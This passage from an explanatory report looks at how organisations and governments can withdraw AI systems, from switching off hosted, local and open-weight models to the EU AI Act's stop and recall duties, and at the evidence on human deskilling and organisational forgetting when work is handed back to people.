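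A single organisation can still stop using its own copy. The insurer would shut down the server that runs the model and cancel the model's login to the payment software, and it could also delete the files. This takes minutes and needs nobody's permission. A developer could not stop the insurer's copy without its consent, so the June order would not have interrupted its claims and no retirement date would apply. Many organisations, however, rent the large computers that such models need from a cloud host. The host can cut them off, but they can take the same files to another host.

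Governments have even less control over open-weight models. Thorlin argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that a series of rulings has left the US government only a narrow legal path to regulating them. Trump's unpublished AI framework says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are one possible chokepoint, because a copy of a very large model is of little use without suitable hardware.

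Choosing an open-weight model can mean accepting a weaker one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an undated article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the performance gap at about 15%. They thought open-weight models might keep closing that gap, especially if political and commercial pressure encouraged their development.

The narrower the gap between closed and open-weight models, the less a government can achieve by stopping a closed one. If it keeps a closed model offline for long enough, a comparable open-weight model may appear, which the government couldn't withdraw by letter. If the insurer has staff who can run an open-weight model, accepting somewhat weaker performance may be reasonable, because the developer can't switch the model off.

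### The three arrangements compared

The speeds for a provider and a government acting on a rented model come from the events of June 2026. The other speeds are estimates of how long each technical step normally takes.

| Who acts | Model reached over the internet | Model installed on a device | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Stops sending requests; immediate, for that user only | Turns off the feature or deletes the app; immediate, for that device only | Closes or deletes their own copy; immediate |
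| Deploying organisation | Cancels its key and the system's logins; minutes | Removes the app remotely; minutes for connected devices, longer for the rest | Shuts down its server and cancels the model's logins; minutes |
| Model provider | Removes the model from its service; hours | Sends an update or refuses a licence; hours to weeks, and some devices may never connect | Ends downloads; immediate, but existing copies still work |
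| Cloud host | Stops offering the model, or cuts off the provider; hours | Nothing, unless part of the work runs in the cloud | Shuts down the servers it rents out; hours, but customers can move their files |
| Government | Orders the provider to act; under five hours in June 2026 | Orders an update or bans sales; as slow as the update | Orders organisations within its jurisdiction to stop, one at a time |
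| What keeps running | The provider's other models, and sometimes the same model through another service | Copies on devices that have not received the change | Every other copy, and every model that people have made from it |

An organisation that depends on a system can always stop its own use of it, but it can prevent the model's developer from stopping the system first only if the model is open-weight. Control over the timing matters for every form of withdrawal, because an organisation that picks the date can hire people or test another model beforehand. When the Pentagon set about removing Claude in 2026, it could plan a phase-out because it was the customer, whereas Fable's users had one evening to prepare.

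### Powers to stop a system under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these switches a legal basis. Its two most relevant articles apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or set prices for life insurance. Ordinary claims handling is not on the high-risk list, so the articles probably would not apply to the invented insurer.

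Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output in any particular case, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This gives the organisation that uses the system a way to switch it off, even if another company built it.

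Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations that use it. The Act narrowly defines withdrawing a system as preventing its further supply, and recalling it as getting it back from the organisations that have it or putting it out of use there. Under Article 79, national authorities can order the same measures and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. A provider that rents out its software could comply in an afternoon. One that had published its system for download could warn the users it knew about, but could not disable their copies.

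Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles, now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes their design.

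When the duties apply, the stop button will have to work, but Article 14 does not require anyone to be able to take over the task. For software that pays claims, the obvious safe state is to pay nothing, so an insurer could comply fully with the article and still leave most of its customers waiting to be paid. Other EU rules, on exit plans and on changing cloud provider, come closer to addressing this problem.

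## What happens to human skill while AI does the work

A stop button is most useful when someone nearby can take over the system's job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation of why that person may be badly out of practice.

### The operator kept for emergencies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about automated industrial plants. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the controls and take over if they failed. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and makes the process swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so after years of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best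 what they use often. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing. Before automation, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in a sudden emergency. An insurance handler who takes over a half-finished injury claim also has to read the file first, but the claimant can usually wait a day.

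The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

People use "deskilling" for several problems that would cost the hypothetical insurer very different amounts to fix. A handler who has lost a skill needs practice, while a recruit who never learned it needs teaching. Someone who can do the work by hand but is reluctant to do so needs an incentive, such as better pay.

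It is also possible that the person's skill hasn't changed. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people may do worse after losing a tool simply because the tool was useful. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet, as accountants were before spreadsheets existed. Heydari (2026) notes in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that a test without AI also doesn't show how good someone would have become by never using it. Finding that out requires a comparison group that did the same work unaided, which some of the best-known studies lack.

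### Losing a skill

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres where doctors used colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software for spotting growths, then switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

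Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against blaming AI alone for the fall in detection rates, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study by Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group that carried on without AI. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme partway through, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

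With the software switched on, the study's centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than their doctors had found before the centres introduced it. It is unclear whether the software only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' performance or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Even if the software caused the fall, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it, because these doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the problem might clear up much faster than a loss of skill would.

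*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors did before, during and after a period of using AI software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate at the start.

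Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and the rest of the Norwegian team suggest that doctors do worse unaided only while they are still using AI for other patients. That would be good news for anyone planning to withdraw AI completely, but a modest loss remains possible. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, compared with an estimated fall of 31% in the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of ordinary experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

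In a study by Okumura and colleagues, as summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after the AI software arrived, and doctors who were already good improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls these findings reassuring. But the study lasted only three years, and the doctors might have improved as much or more without the software.

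Airline pilots have long worked with automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them on routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The sample was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so some of them may never have been good at the tasks they did badly. Slides from NASA nevertheless generalize from the study: hand-eye skills last if they were learned well, while recalling procedures and reasoning through steps need regular practice.

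Research outside aviation supports this. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on trained skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without use, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical person below about 92% of the group's original scores. Physical tasks suffered less than cognitive ones. The analysis measures loss from the end of training, so it probably overstates the loss for a handler with twenty years' experience. But claims handling is almost entirely cognitive work, so a former handler can't count on their skills lasting as well as a pilot's manual flying skills.

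### Never learning it

AI can also prevent experienced workers from learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Most had been programming for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

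In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used a chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test than programmers who worked without AI. (Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%.) The chatbot users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves, which is probably how they learned to find them.

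Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by how they had worked:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
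| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups were tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the more curious programmers might have scored well with any method. Still, people who used the fastest method knew little about the library afterward, and those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer. The experiment covered barely an hour of work and included no follow-up test. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which don't require them to think through a series of questions.

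In schools, AI's effect on skill seems to depend on how the tool is designed. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students GPT-4 for maths practice. The students did better while they had it, but worse than a control group in a later exam without it. A version that acted as a tutor largely avoided this harm. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the experiment using a statistical method suited to its small number of groups, and found weaker evidence that ordinary GPT-4 did harm. They also found no detectable difference in exam results between the control group and students who had used the tutor, although the tutor group had made large gains in practice.

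Evidence over longer periods is observational. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Some appeared to use AI to practise more effectively and others to avoid practising. Both groups can submit the same work online, but only the first seems to get through the qualifying rounds of two major contests that ban AI. When the insurer hires 34 handlers, a portfolio of well-settled claims would likewise no longer prove that an applicant could settle one alone.

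Most of the junior programmers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. One feared never becoming as good as people who had grown up without AI.

Learners can also pick up the AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical trainees took advice from an AI with a systematic bias and then repeated the bias when they worked alone. They were slightly more accurate in cases where the AI had been right. If the insurer's system had consistently underpaid one kind of injury, people who learned the job from it might keep underpaying that injury after the system was removed.

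### Being unwilling to work without AI

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered people's reluctance to give up AI while studying how it affects developers' speed (METR, 2026). In early 2025 it had found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. That August it began a second study with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

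Some developers declined to join METR's new study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. A developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR concluded that its results, which showed signs of a modest speed-up, probably underestimated the benefit of AI because the tasks on which it helped most were missing.

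These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most of them must have been capable of the work. METR thinks the main reason was that they expected AI to help more than before. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Unlike METR, an employer can order staff to work without AI, but they can leave for a firm that allows it. The insurer might therefore have to pay returning handlers more than it did originally, even if they had kept their skills.

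In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people barred from using AI used it anyway, and after stricter warnings about a quarter still did. The participants were crowd workers with little reason to care about learning the software library, so their behaviour may reflect how people treat paid online tasks more than dependence on AI.

Some people still want to do the work themselves after it has been automated. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought operators valued the confidence and status that came with being able to run it.

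Even brief use of AI may make people give up sooner. In Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), three randomised experiments with 1,222 people took GPT-5 away without warning and then set three more problems:

| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by people who never had it |
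|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but participants with AI could qualify by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people with an unaided test instead. The difference in scores shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst in that experiment, solving 65%, whereas those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as the control group.

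Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel unusually slow, though the control group had also just had more practice. Participants faced no penalty for skipping a problem, unlike an employee with a manager and a deadline. The researchers didn't retest them hours or days later, so the effect might have disappeared by the next morning.

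### How quickly skill comes back

An organisation can change its rules much faster than its staff can regain their skills. Heydari observes that giving a task back to a person doesn't immediately restore their skill at it. But people generally relearn faster than they first learned. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of syllables, forgetting them and timing how long he took to learn them again.

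This evidence doesn't come close to showing how soon a claims handler could resume handling claims after five years of supervising AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy study comes closest because it followed professionals after AI was withdrawn. Its experienced doctors showed no significant loss to recover from, but they had used the software for months rather than years and had never stopped doing colonoscopies. The software drew a box around a suspected growth, while the doctor still guided the camera and removed any growths. The insurer's AI settles entire claims, so a supervisor may get no practice in most of the job.

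Recovering a skill probably also depends on how soon people find out whether they were right. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback. A doctor can send a growth to a laboratory and soon learn what it was. A claims handler who undervalues an injury may not find out until the claimant appeals months later, and may never hear about an overpayment. Practising on old claims with known outcomes could shorten the wait, if people, not the AI, had settled them.

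A rough order for rehiring follows from this. Handlers who left recently and had settled claims for years should need the least help, though even they would have to learn any new rules. People who have only supervised the AI are closer to beginners than you would expect from their job titles. Actual beginners have no earlier skill to recover, so the insurer should plan to train them fully.

### Whether supervising is enough practice

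Bainbridge gave several reasons to doubt that monitoring keeps people's skills fresh. If it did, the insurer could have its 6 handlers watch the AI, and they would have very little to relearn. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people stop paying full attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a firm installed a computer because it decides better than people, a human monitor may have no sound way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

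Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This is only a correlation, and better pilots may find flying more absorbing. But it suggests that supervisors can preserve their skill by paying attention, and that a claims handler who forms their own view of a claim before looking at the AI's settlement would keep more skill than one who just clicks "approve".

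Shen and Tamkin's quiz results suggest which abilities supervision might preserve. The gap between the two groups was smallest on questions about reading code, probably because everyone had read plenty of it. It was largest on diagnosing errors, the ability a supervisor most needs. People seem to learn to diagnose errors partly by making them, and a supervisor whose AI seldom fails gets few chances to learn.

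The insurer's handlers have one advantage over Bainbridge's operators. They still decide 100 claims a week themselves, which takes up two thirds of their time. If those claims cover the full range of the work, they could keep 6 people competent for years. If the AI passes on only disputed injuries, the handlers will become very good at those and gradually forget how to settle a claim for a flooded kitchen quickly. The insurer could vary the claims it sends them at almost no cost. Some would take longer to settle than if the AI had handled them, but the handlers would still be able to teach the whole job.

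### What people learn instead

Some of the skills people lose aren't worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when an AI can supply it. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, but getting better at designing software and directing agents.

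AI can also help people do work they couldn't do before. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work that had been out of their reach. Many said they had learned new skills in the process. These are self-reports, and a developer who builds something with AI in an unfamiliar language may overestimate how much they could build alone. But Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised writing with AI later wrote better without it.

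How much these gains help depends on the form of withdrawal. An engineer who is good at directing agents can test a replacement system, or decide which tasks to take away from the current one, without writing much code by hand. Engineers do need to write code by hand if the work returns to people or an emergency takes every available AI system offline. An organisation that expects only to change vendors can therefore let far more of its old skills go than one that may have to do the work itself.

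## What organisations lose: staff, manual procedures and memory

An organisation can lose the ability to do something even when everyone who works there is good at their job. In the fifth year, each of the insurer's 6 handlers can still settle a claim for a burst pipe. But settling 1,000 claims a week also required people who booked surveyors, chased medical reports and recovered money from other insurers, and who knew what order to do these things in. Organisational forgetting is the loss of this kind of ability as staff, routines and records disappear.

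### How the ability disappears

When the insurer cuts posts, it loses what only those people knew, such as which builders will work on a Sunday. It also breaks up routines that several people shared. A handler may have sent every head injury claim to a particular colleague without knowing what he did with them. After he leaves, her part of the job still makes sense to her, so she may not notice that anything is missing.

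Manual procedures go out of date too. The AI contacts surveyors through a data link, so nobody updates the phone list. The letter templates still quote a law that Parliament has changed. An outdated manual can be more dangerous than none, because someone who finds it in an emergency will probably trust it.

Records may survive only in a form that suits the system being replaced. A handler's file might have explained why she set aside £8,000 for a knee injury. The AI may store just the amount, a score and the version of the model that produced them, so when the contract ends the insurer would get a spreadsheet of settlements without reasons. Language models can avoid this by writing an explanation for every claim, which few handlers had time to do, although the explanation may not match how the model arrived at the figure. The insurer would also need its own copy of those explanations, in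 files it can open without the vendor's software.

### Fewer beginners

Organisations often start by delegating simple work, which is also the work beginners learn on. Matthew Beane described a similar problem in a 2019 study of surgical training. In open surgery the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so trainees get to operate. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can do nearly everything from a console, so most trainees in the study mainly watched. A minority became skilled anyway, partly by practising on simulators and finding operations where they had little supervision.

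Employers may be hiring fewer beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly. Other economists attribute much of the decline to higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic.

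The shortage of experts arrives years after the cut in hiring. Suppose the insurer used to take on four trainees every January, and a trainee needs five years to learn to handle the worst injury claims alone. The insurer stops hiring in year 1 and starts again in year 5. Trainees hired before the stop keep qualifying through year 5, so managers who count their experts in year 4 will see nothing wrong. The first of the new trainees qualify in year 10, which means nobody qualifies in years 6 to 9.

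### How fast factories forget

Economists have measured organisational forgetting mostly in factories, where output and working hours are easy to count. The more aircraft or ships a factory has built, the fewer hours it needs for the next one. A common formula is h = aK^(−b), where h is the hours per unit, K is accumulated experience, a is the value of h when K is 1, and b determines how quickly h falls as K rises. In the simplest version, K is the number of units ever built, so it can only rise.

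In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War, and concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. They modelled accumulated experience, K, as K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1), where q(t−1) is last month's output and λ is the share of experience that survives each month. kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary by César Hidalgo that puts their estimate of the monthly loss at 15% to 25%.

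C. Lanier Benkard found slower forgetting in a 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. The labour hours needed for each aircraft fell at first but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, which the simplest learning-curve formula can't explain. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its experience a month. He also accounted for the fact that workers could apply only part of what they had learned to a later version of the aircraft.

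Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original shipyard records in the US National Archives and accounted for changes in what the yards were building, since a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will slow down even if it has forgotten nothing. Thompson found much less forgetting than earlier work had, and possibly none. Hidalgo gives the revised rate as 3% to 6% a month.

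If an organisation stops the work completely and loses a fraction d of its experience each month, (1 − d)^n remains after n months:

| Estimate | Monthly loss | Left after one year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, upper figure | 25% | 3% | 0.003% |
| Argote and colleagues, lower figure | 15% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Benkard | 4% | 61% | 23% |
| Thompson, upper figure quoted by Hidalgo | 6% | 48% | 11% |
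| Thompson, lower figure quoted by Hidalgo | 3% | 69% | 33% |
| Thompson, if forgetting was zero | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When a factory loses experience, its productivity falls by a smaller percentage. If each doubling of experience cuts the hours per unit by 20% (b is about 0.32), a factory losing experience at Benkard's rate of 39% a year would need 17% more hours per unit after a year's pause and 60% more after three years. At 25% a month, it would need three times as many hours after one year and 28 times as many after three. The last figure is absurd, since even a yard's first ships took only a few times as many hours as its later ones. The formula is therefore unreliable over long gaps, and the 25% estimate is a poor guide to the effect of stopping work for years.

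Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, questioned how much aircraft makers forget. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* reports on cost data for the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners in the months around a strike. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had replaced the strikers on the production line and kept the knowledge of how to build the aircraft. This doesn't refute Benkard, because strikers return to their old jobs, whereas many workers laid off in a long slump never do.

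Staff turnover may well matter more than fading skill. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* separated the two effects using data on ambulance companies and their workers, and found that the effect of turnover was about twice as large. If the same were true of claims handling, the insurer would keep more of its ability by moving former handlers to other jobs in the company than by giving the remaining 6 extra practice.

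None of these studies covered people who had handed their work to software, but the formula helps to explain why the insurer can lose more experience than its individual handlers do. Before the AI arrived, each handler settled 25 claims a week. The remaining 6 settle about 17 each, so each gets a third less practice, while the number of claims that people settle across the company has fallen by nine tenths. At Benkard's rate, a company that had handled claims at the old volume for many years would have 18% of its original experience left after five years at the new volume.

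### An accounting firm that dropped its software

A Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees, which also did accounting for other firms, automated one of its accountants' hardest tasks and then removed the software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and described it more fully, using further interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

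The task was tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over several years, a practice called depreciation. In Finland a company can record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another in its tax return, so someone has to track the difference every year. The law and the tax office give little practical guidance, and accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

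In 2008 the company bought specialised software for this. An accountant entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the rest. It produced reports laid out like the official tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It made so few mistakes that the accountants stopped checking its reports before submitting them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

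The company took precautions. It made one accountant the software's "key user", who went to outside training and taught the others, and the software could display explanations of its calculations. But managers encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training without requiring it, and never tested what they knew. The accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One of them, whom the researchers call Amy, had never done the work without the software. She often stopped listening in internal training because the software would apply any new rules anyway.

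In 2015 senior managers replaced this software and the main accounting system with a single system, so that the whole company would use the same one. They didn't realise how much of the work the old software had been doing. The accountants asked for some features but couldn't list everything they needed, and the project left out one important function as a "luxury feature". The key user disliked the decision and soon left.

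Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't add up. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The old software had done this automatically, and according to Amy the accountants "kind of didn't even know" that anyone needed to, so they had no reason to look up how. The company had to hire consultants from the old software's vendor, who worked out the missing amounts in Excel and produced correct tax reports.

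The accountants then taught themselves the task again. They could still open old client records in an offline copy of the software, so they copied its report form into Excel and worked backwards from the figures to see how it had calculated them. They read the manual and the tax rules, consulted colleagues in other departments and solved example cases in workshops. Managers made training at the chamber of commerce compulsory. The accountants also wrote the manuals that the company had lacked. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping was unhappy that she now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

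The company's IT managers saw this as replacing one accounting system with another, but it left the accountants doing the task themselves again, which nobody had planned. The company later tried to re-automate the repetitive parts, while expecting each team to understand the work well enough to manage without constant help from its leader.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two vicious circles. Accountants who trusted the software paid less attention, became less skilled and found the manual work harder, so they relied on the software even more. Managers saw good results and had little reason to insist on training. Because the software worked, neither circle produced visible mistakes. The researchers suggest that managers watch for three warning signs instead: staff no longer know what the software is doing, don't keep up with the rules, or submit its output without checking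 it.

The evidence is detailed but narrow. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four had lost skills themselves, and nobody had tested the accountants before or after. The two papers also give different figures for how long the company used the software, over a decade in the first and seven years in the second. Recovery might well have taken longer elsewhere, because this company had the old records, a vendor willing to help and a head of department who was an expert in the task.

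### Hospitals forced back to paper

A cyberattack tests an organisation's fallback procedures without warning. On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's public health service with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. The health service shut down all its computer systems to stop the attack spreading. The attackers handed over the key for free within a week, but technicians took until September to restore nearly all the systems.

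Emergency departments stayed open, and Covid vaccinations continued. Staff wrote notes by hand and delivered test results in person or by phone. But hospitals postponed radiotherapy and many scans, and appointments fell by 80% in some parts of the service. Many Irish hospitals had never given up paper charts, which probably made the switch to paper easier. The Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin that used electronic records, cancelled outpatient visits for everyone except women at least 36 weeks pregnant.

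Ascension, which ran about 140 hospitals in the United States, detected a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024 and didn't finish restoring its electronic patient records until mid-June. Its hospitals kept treating patients, using paper charts, but several sent ambulances elsewhere for a time. Nurses in Wichita, Kansas, told KFF Health News about two near misses. One nurse almost gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing, and another almost gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug because she couldn't scan it. Nurses on older paper systems were used to working without scanners.

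Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. They also found that hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. A planned return to manual work would be less dangerous, because an attack comes without warning and can also disable phones and medical equipment.

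The hospitals still had all their doctors and nurses but could do much less without their records and the connections between departments. They coped by postponing whatever could wait, such as routine scans, but they could not postpone a baby's medicine. They also knew that their computers would come back, so nobody had to recruit staff or design a permanent paper system. Even the four months in Ireland therefore show only how well a fallback works temporarily.

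### What remains after a system is removed

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations wrongly treat removing an AI system as a purely technical shutdown. Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for effects that continue to influence the organisation after the system is gone. The paper describes six kinds, each with a question for identifying it. The last column below applies these questions to the Finnish accounting firm, using the evidence from Rinta-Kahila and colleagues.

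| Kind of debris | Question | The accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | Not at first; they were improving after about two years |
| Procedural | Does the way of working still assume that the system's output exists? | Yes; nobody recorded the differences in depreciation |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Old records survived, and staff learned from them |
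| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the organisation? | A client asked how it could trust the figures |
| Accountability | Can the organisation name who is responsible for putting things right? | The accountants were legally responsible for the reports throughout |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from the system's decisions? | No sign of this |

"Debris" describes procedures and records better than it describes a missing skill. Suppose the insurer's AI had marked some customers as likely to exaggerate their injuries. The labels would stay in the customers' files after the insurer removed the system, and newly hired handlers might mistake them for an experienced colleague's judgement. The old system could then still influence what the insurer paid, even after people had taken over every claim.

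Frimpong says AI debris can be measured but doesn't measure any. One of the paper's two main examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. Frimpong admits that no independent evidence shows whether the tool affected how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, so its lasting influence is an inference.

The paper also proposes a checklist for removing a system. Its steps include archiving the system's decisions, comparing the organisation's procedures before and after the AI, checking whether staff have lost skills, and naming someone responsible for the remaining problems. Frimpong doubts that many organisations would do this voluntarily, since they would be producing evidence against themselves, and thinks regulators or large customers would have to require it.

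Archived decisions can help staff relearn a task as well as help assign blame. The Finnish accountants relearned theirs partly from the old software's records. Under the checklist, an organisation looks for lost skills only after it has decided to withdraw the system, which would have been too late for some of the accountants' problems. The company needed to check its accountants' skills before 2015, while the key user still worked there and the accountants could compare their own calculations with the software's.

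## The cost of going back, and when dependence becomes permanent

The Finnish accountants relearned their task because their new software couldn't do it. An organisation whose AI still works is under less pressure to do the same. It may be able to return the work to people but never do so, because the change wouldn't be worth it.

### What a return to people costs

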